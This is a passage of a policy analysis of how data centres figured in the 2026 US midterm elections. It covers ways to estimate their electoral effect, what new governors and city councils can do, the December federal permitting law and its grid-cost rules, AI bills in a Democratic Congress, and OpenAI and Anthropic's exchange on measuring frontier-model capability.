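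### Separating data centres from the national swing

Republicans lost ground almost everywhere, including in contests with no obvious connection to data centres. As of 5 November, Democrats had gained a net 262 state legislative seats and increased their numbers in 54 chambers across 33 states, according to Bonatesta. Republicans had not gained ground in any chamber. An issue that mattered mainly in places with planned data centres could hardly explain such a widespread swing.

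Opposition to Trump is a better explanation. About four in ten voters told the AP that they meant their vote for Congress to oppose him, and PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) describes most voters as exhausted and exasperated by him. Prices also hurt his party. Data centres may have made both problems worse, since Trump defended them and people blamed them for higher bills. This overlap makes their separate effect harder to measure.

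Individual upsets do not settle how much data centres affected the results. Aronoff cites the Democrats' unexpected win in New Jersey's 2nd congressional district as a sign of their influence. But the biggest landslide in half a century will produce upsets in many districts, and there will often be a data centre nearby, whether or not it affected the vote.

Brown won Ohio by about five points, so Husted would have needed about 2.5 per cent of voters to switch from Brown to him. In TrueDot.ai's national survey, 3 per cent of voters called data centres their most important issue. If the share was similar in Ohio, and a third of these voters had switched to Brown because of data centres, that would have added about 2 points to his lead. Data centres alone would have decided the race only if more than four in five of these voters had switched.

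The effect in Ohio could have been larger. Democrats advertised heavily on data centres there, so more than 3 per cent of Ohioans may have put the issue first. Others may have changed their vote over several complaints at once. But most people who put data centres first were probably Democrats already, so an effect of a point or two is more plausible than one of five points.

#### What county results could show

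County results offer a better test because they allow comparisons between places with and without data-centre disputes. Researchers could match each county where a developer had proposed a data centre with others in the same state that had similar incomes, population density and past votes, then compare how much the vote in each group had shifted since 2024. If the Democratic margin rose by 12 points in counties with a proposal and by 10 in the matched counties, the national and statewide swing would account for 10 points and the proposals for perhaps 2.

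They would also need to check earlier elections. Developers often look for land at the edge of growing cities, and these places may have been changing politically for other reasons. If, between 2022 and 2024, the counties with proposals had already moved 2 points more towards Democrats than their matches, the apparent effect in 2026 would disappear.

Places that held ballot measures allow a closer comparison. Researchers could use results from precincts, the small areas that report their own votes, to check whether Democrats made unusual gains where opposition to data centres was strongest. If 85 per cent of voters in a precinct backed a ban and the Republican share barely changed, that would suggest that opposition to the data centre had little effect on which party people chose. That pattern would fit both the landslides on local measures and the Republicans in the CBS exit poll.

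Comparing counties would miss an effect that reached a whole state. Higher capacity prices raise bills even for people far from any data centre, and a television advertisement reaches every county in range of the station. Campaign researchers often measure the effect of advertising by comparing neighbouring counties that receive different stations. They could use the same method to test whether Brown gained more where viewers had seen more of his advertisements about Husted.

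Comparing candidates on the same ballot would remove most of the effect of the national swing, since the same people voted for all of them. Texas is a good place to try this. Clayton Tucker, the first Democrat to win the race for agriculture commissioner there since 1986, told the Associated Press that his pledge to fight data centres was critical to his victory. If he did better than other Democrats running statewide, particularly in ranching counties with planned data centres, that would support his claim. The swing probably explains his victory if he did no better than Democrats who had hardly mentioned the subject.

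## After the vote: governors-elect, Congress and the companies

Most of the winners could not act on their promises until January 2027. In the five weeks after the election, several city councils restricted data centres, while the outgoing Congress passed a law to speed up construction of the power supply that data centres depend on.

### What the new governors can do

ABC News's list of states where Democrats won full control of state government includes Michigan and Wisconsin but not Texas, Georgia or Ohio. The new Democratic governors of those three states will need Republican votes to pass laws. Without new laws, they can still give orders to state agencies and, in Texas and Ohio, appoint utility commissioners.

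| State | Democrats control both chambers | Who chooses utility commissioners | What the governor could do alone | What needs a new law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | No | Governor, with Senate approval | Ask regulators to continue Abbott's audit | Labour rules, ending the sales tax exemption |
| Georgia | No | Voters | Little beyond directing state agencies | A lasting statewide pause, ending the sales tax exemption |
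| Ohio | No | Governor, with Senate approval | Keep the existing pause on tax breaks | Repealing the tax breaks |
| Michigan | Yes | Governor, with Senate approval | Direct state agencies | A lasting pause, changes to tax breaks |
| Wisconsin | Yes | Governor, with Senate approval | Direct the agencies that study and permit projects | Disclosure rules, ending the sales tax exemption |

#### Texas

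Gina Hinojosa's plans matter most to the industry because about a quarter of the AI infrastructure planned in the United States is in Texas, according to a CNN figure cited in *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026). As governor-elect, she said that she did not hate data centres themselves, but hated "the way they are taking advantage of Texas" (TechRadar, *I hate the way they are taking advantage of Texas*). She wants a law requiring developers to hire union labour and stop using non-disclosure agreements. She also wants to give local communities a say and end tax subsidies.

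Accounts differ on how long her pause would last. According to KFYI's *Hinojosa Seeks Halt On New Texas Data Centers* (2026), it would end when the legislature meets in January. That meeting is on 12 January and a new governor normally takes office a week later, so the pause would be over before she could impose it. Bickerton reports a more meaningful pause, lasting until legislators pass "real protections".

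The regular session ends on 31 May. If legislators passed nothing by then, the pause would continue and only Hinojosa could call them back, so Republicans who want construction to resume would have a reason to negotiate. They could instead pass a bill to end the pause, but she could veto it, and an override takes two-thirds of each chamber.

It is less certain that she can impose a pause. Abbott ordered his through regulators he had appointed, but Texas utility commissioners serve staggered six-year terms, and a new governor cannot simply dismiss the ones she inherits. Her easiest option is probably to ask them to continue Abbott's audit. They might agree, since the state's queue for grid connections would remain unmanageable under a Democratic governor.

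#### Georgia and Ohio

Keisha Lance Bottoms will have less influence over electricity rates than the other four, because Georgia's voters elect the commissioners. The statewide pause she has called for depends on the legislature. *Where they stand* (Bunch, 2026) reports that legislators considered a pause in 2026 but passed no significant rules on data centres.

She may have a better chance on taxes. A state report estimated that Georgia would lose $2.5 billion in revenue to its data-centre tax breaks in 2026, and members of both parties had been interested in cutting them. Legislators voted in 2024 to suspend the exemption for new projects for two years, but the Republican governor, Brian Kemp, vetoed the bill. Bottoms would presumably sign a similar one.

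A new law would come too late for many projects. Metro Atlanta had more data-centre space under construction in the first half of 2026 than any other part of the country. Hansen (2026), in *How will Georgia's data center deluge fare after midterm elections?*, says development could also slow because investors have become less enthusiastic about the industry.

In Ohio, Amy Acton will inherit a pause on data-centre tax breaks from her Republican predecessor, which will stay in place unless she ends it. The state's five utility commissioners serve five-year terms, with one normally ending each year, so unless someone resigns, Acton will not have appointed a majority until 2029. But she does not need new commissioners to get a reasonable tariff, because the commission has already approved AEP Ohio's strict terms for large data centres. Ohio's capacity price problem comes from the PJM market,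 which no governor controls.

#### Michigan, Wisconsin and New Hampshire

David Crowley of Wisconsin is in a much stronger position. Two days after the election, he told the Associated Press that he was discussing what to propose once he took office. The ideas included requiring developers to disclose more about their water and energy use, ensuring that a community supports a project before it goes ahead, and protecting ratepayers and taxpayers from its energy costs.

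Disclosure and community consent would probably need new laws, which a Democratic legislature could pass. The state's utility commission can already set terms that protect ratepayers. The outgoing governor, Tony Evers, a Democrat, appointed the current commissioners, so Crowley does not have to wait for new ones. Crowley promised in October to end the sales tax exemption, and with few Republican obstacles left, he will have trouble explaining any failure to do so.

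Michigan's next governor, also a Democrat, likewise has a friendly legislature and commissioners appointed by another Democrat, Gretchen Whitmer. But construction unions, and towns that want the tax revenue, also have influence among Democrats. In Maine, Democrats failed to enact a moratorium even though they controlled the legislature and the governorship.

New Hampshire's Republican governor, Kelly Ayotte, planned to put a pause in the state's 2027 budget. Legislators would have to approve the budget, but they cannot reject it as easily as a separate bill, because the state needs a budget to keep operating.

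### City councils after the election

Cities could act at once. On 6 November Lauren McLean, the mayor of Boise, Idaho, proposed a moratorium on "mega data centers", and the council approved it four days later with immediate effect. McLean said she was "pulling the emergency brake" because Idaho had no statewide moratorium. According to Greenwood, no company had applied to build such a data centre in Boise. The moratorium therefore gave officials time to write rules before a developer had money at stake.

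On 9 November, the city council of Edmond, Oklahoma, voted 5–0 to extend its existing moratorium until 30 June 2027 to allow more time to study possible rules and land use.

The Memphis council also discussed zoning standards for data centres on 9 November but did not vote on any. Its 135-day pause dates from 20 October, so the city has until early March to agree on permanent rules or extend the pause. The council in Marshalltown, Iowa, debated its zoning rules for more than three hours on the same day and sent part of them back to the planning commission. Marshalltown's pause was due to end in December.

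These four cases show how a short moratorium can become a longer one. A council that needs more time than it expected has to extend the moratorium or let developers apply under the old rules, and after the November results extending it was politically safer. The cases do not show a national trend, since Greenwood chose them because they had acted or were considering action, and only Boise's moratorium was new.

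### The December permitting law

Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act on 3 December. In *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law* (2026), the White House promises faster permits, lower costs and more jobs. Two Democratic senators, Martin Heinrich and Sheldon Whitehouse, and two Republicans, Shelley Moore Capito and Mike Lee, had introduced the bill in September. It runs to nearly 500 pages and covers energy, transport and industrial projects.

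Before a federal agency approves a pipeline or a power line, it usually has to study the effects under the National Environmental Policy Act, and opponents can sue if they think the study is inadequate. The new law changes this process in several ways, according to Geman (2026), in *House sends sweeping energy permitting bill to Trump*:

- It limits how long these reviews may take and what they must consider, and does the same for reviews under the Clean Water Act.
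- It sets new limits on lawsuits. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, warned that opponents would have 150 days to sue instead of five years, according to Inquisitr's *House votes 213-210 to advance Trump-backed energy permitting bill* (2026).
- It protects permits that the government has already issued. Renewable energy companies wanted this because the Trump administration had obstructed their projects.
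- It gives federal regulators more power to approve large transmission lines and to oversee how utilities plan them.

The permitting changes affect data centres mostly through their electricity supply. A data centre on private farmland may need few federal permits, and a county can still refuse to rezone the land. But developers often wait longer for power than for the building. Blum (2026), in *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*, calls power the industry's biggest obstacle and therefore considers the legislation "very much a data center bill", although its text is broader. The changes could allow gas pipelines, solar farms and transmission lines to supply new data centres sooner.

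The law also creates a programme to give local governments technical advice on data centres. That could help small towns with only one planner, though it gives them no new power to refuse a project.

#### What data centres must pay

The law also requires AI data centres, cryptocurrency mines and similar large users to pay all the transmission costs that regulators assign to them, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Enacts Law Making Eligible Data Centers Responsible for Assigned Grid Costs* (2026). Utilities must obtain a financial guarantee or other funding before they build for such a customer, and the customer may still owe the money after it ends its contract. These terms resemble the Ratepayer Protection Act, which Heinrich had blocked in September because states could ignore it. Unlike that bill, the new law imposes a federal requirement, at least for transmission, where the federal government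 already sets the prices.

Heinrich's office said that data centres could contribute about $55 billion towards transmission over ten years, $35 billion more than under existing policy. Utilities would use the extra money to reduce what other customers pay for transmission. The estimate comes from *Grid Funding from Data Centers in BAAJA* (Goggin, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026), a paper the consultancy Grid Strategies produced with support from the philanthropic organisation Arnold Ventures.

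The saving for each household would be small. An extra $35 billion over ten years is $3.5 billion a year, and Americans buy roughly 4,000 TWh of electricity a year. Spread evenly, that is about 0.09 cents per kilowatt-hour, or 80 cents a month for a home that uses 900 kilowatt-hours. In the PJM region, data centres' effect on capacity prices costs a home that uses the same amount about $10 a month. The $55 billion does not include capacity.

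Politicians of both parties promised more than this. According to ABC News' *How bipartisan permitting bill could reshape the energy landscape, including data centers* (2026), Energy Secretary Chris Wright said developers now had to supply power for a new data centre and ensure that the surrounding community "does not see an increase in electricity prices". Whitehouse said data centres would pay for grid upgrades without passing any of the costs on to consumers.

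How much the law protects households depends on how far it binds the states. EconoTimes reports that households cannot be charged extra retail costs tied to these facilities. But Goggin and colleagues, writing about the bill a month earlier, describe a "Ratepayer Protection Floor" of further policies that states could choose to adopt. If the final law kept that arrangement, a household's protection still depends largely on its state commission.

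The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has 90 days, until early March 2027, to propose rules on sharing these costs. Geman expects lobbying over what data centres must pay for grid services. According to *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026), the law also requires utilities to report their electricity sales to data centres separately. Separate figures would make it easier to check whether other customers are subsidising data centres.

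#### Who voted for it

The Senate passed the bill by 62 votes to 33 on 19 November, with support from 15 Democrats, including Chuck Schumer. Two Republicans, Josh Hawley and Mike Rounds, voted against it. The House passed it on 1 December by 249 to 176. Forty-six Democrats voted for it, but most of the party opposed it.

The Democrats' allies were also divided. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, and the large renewable energy associations supported the bill. Many environmental groups opposed it because it would also speed up gas pipelines and, they said, weaken environmental law. A campaigner at Oil Change International called it "a massive giveaway to the data center industry". Catherine Cortez Masto, a Nevada Democrat, objected to changes that would reduce the role of Native American tribes in reviews of historic sites.

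Fitzgerald (2026), in *Trump signs energy permitting overhaul into law*, reports that local officials in Loudoun County, Virginia, and Senator Tim Kaine worried that the law would speed up data centre growth and raise utility bills. The worry is reasonable, since the law speeds up power projects now and leaves regulators to settle the details of who pays.

Within a month of voters backing almost every local restriction on data centres, Congress passed a law that will probably help companies build more of them. This is consistent with most candidates' promises to make data centres pay rather than to stop them. Supporters of the bill also had reason to hurry because, Blum reports, any version was less likely to pass once Democrats took control in January.

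### AI bills in a Democratic Congress

Congress had not overridden state AI laws by early December, and it was about to become less likely to do so. The new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, and Democrats will then decide which bills reach a vote. Until then, Republicans could bring a bill to the floor in either chamber, but they needed at least seven Democratic votes in the Senate. The permitting bill shows that Democrats would vote for a compromise they had helped to write. The nearest equivalent on AI was the Obernolte–Trahan draft, which some in industry and the labour movement opposed.

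They do not agree on what those bills should contain. Franzen sees no single Democratic mandate on AI in the election result. The senior Democrats on two important committees, who would usually become chairs when their party takes over, disagree about whether to halt new data centres. Frank Pallone, the top Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which handles AI and energy bills, called in July for a nationwide moratorium, according to PYMNTS, a financial news site, citing Politico. Heinrich, his counterpart on the Senate energy committee, opposes a moratorium, arguing that it would push data centres "to the places with the lowest standards", as E&E News' *Heinrich releases data center energy plan* reports.

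Heinrich's objection is weaker against a national halt than against one in a single state, but a national halt is unlikely to become law under Trump. With 54 senators and about 259 House members, Democrats would need six Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and 13 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans to override a veto. A bill on child safety or electricity costs might attract that many Republicans, but a construction moratorium almost certainly would not.

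Democrats can do several things that Trump cannot veto. They can hold hearings and issue subpoenas, for example to obtain the AI model testing framework that the administration completed in August but did not publish. They could also investigate the accord of 29 September. According to Franzen, Semafor reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, started the discussions and circulated wording that ended up in the accord. Senate Democrats can create the select committee on AI that Ruben Gallego requested, and they can reject Trump's nominees to the commission that will write the rules on data centres' grid costs.

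They can also add AI provisions to bills that Trump would find difficult to veto, such as those that fund the government or the armed forces. He could still veto them, as he did the annual defence bill in December 2020, but Congress overrode that veto because many Republicans wanted the rest of the bill. A requirement to test frontier models might survive in the same way if some Republicans supported it. Hawley has already proposed one with a Democrat.

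### How the companies responded

On 5 November OpenAI published commitments to the communities where it develops data centres. In the same document it asked federal, state and local policymakers to write "clear rules for how the industry builds". New laws would also apply to OpenAI's competitors, which the commitments do not cover. A town can rely fully on the commitments only if it writes them into a contract or a permit condition.

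OpenAI's request made sense for a company that needs many new data centres. Many winning candidates had promised moratoriums, so rules it could follow were probably the best outcome available. If OpenAI already intends to pay for its own power, it also loses little when the law makes its rivals do the same. But "clear rules" can be lenient or strict, and the statement that they should "protect residents" doesn't specify which.

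The Data Center Coalition, an industry association, accepted that developers needed to keep building trust. But one of its officials, Dan Diorio, told the Associated Press that moratoriums would have "real world consequences", including lost tax revenue and lost payments from technology companies to host communities. He added that data centres encourage investment in American manufacturing.

The warning about revenue matters more for a town like Jay, Maine, than for a state like Georgia, which already exempts data-centre equipment from sales tax.

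Technology shares fell sharply on 5 November. Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) that investors feared Democrats would slow data-centre construction, but also questioned how AI companies would finance their spending and whether it would pay off.

#### Proposals on the pace of frontier AI

The companies also returned to the question of how fast AI should advance, which Dario Amodei had raised in September. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

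Such an agreement needs a measure of ability that every company accepts. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the actual next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and improving to one in five lowers it to 5. Perplexity takes little computation to calculate, and models with lower scores have generally been more capable.

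Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Jared Kaplan, one of the company's founders, published its own perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought that limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. This can make a model much better at writing software or breaking into computers without making it any better at predicting ordinary text, so a company could stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous.

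Kaplan objected to the measure but not to the idea of limits, so the two companies' positions were closer than the exchange might suggest. But OpenAI proposed an agreement among companies, which would not bind any that refused to join. The companies would still need the antitrust waiver that Amodei had requested, or a law that set the limits for them.
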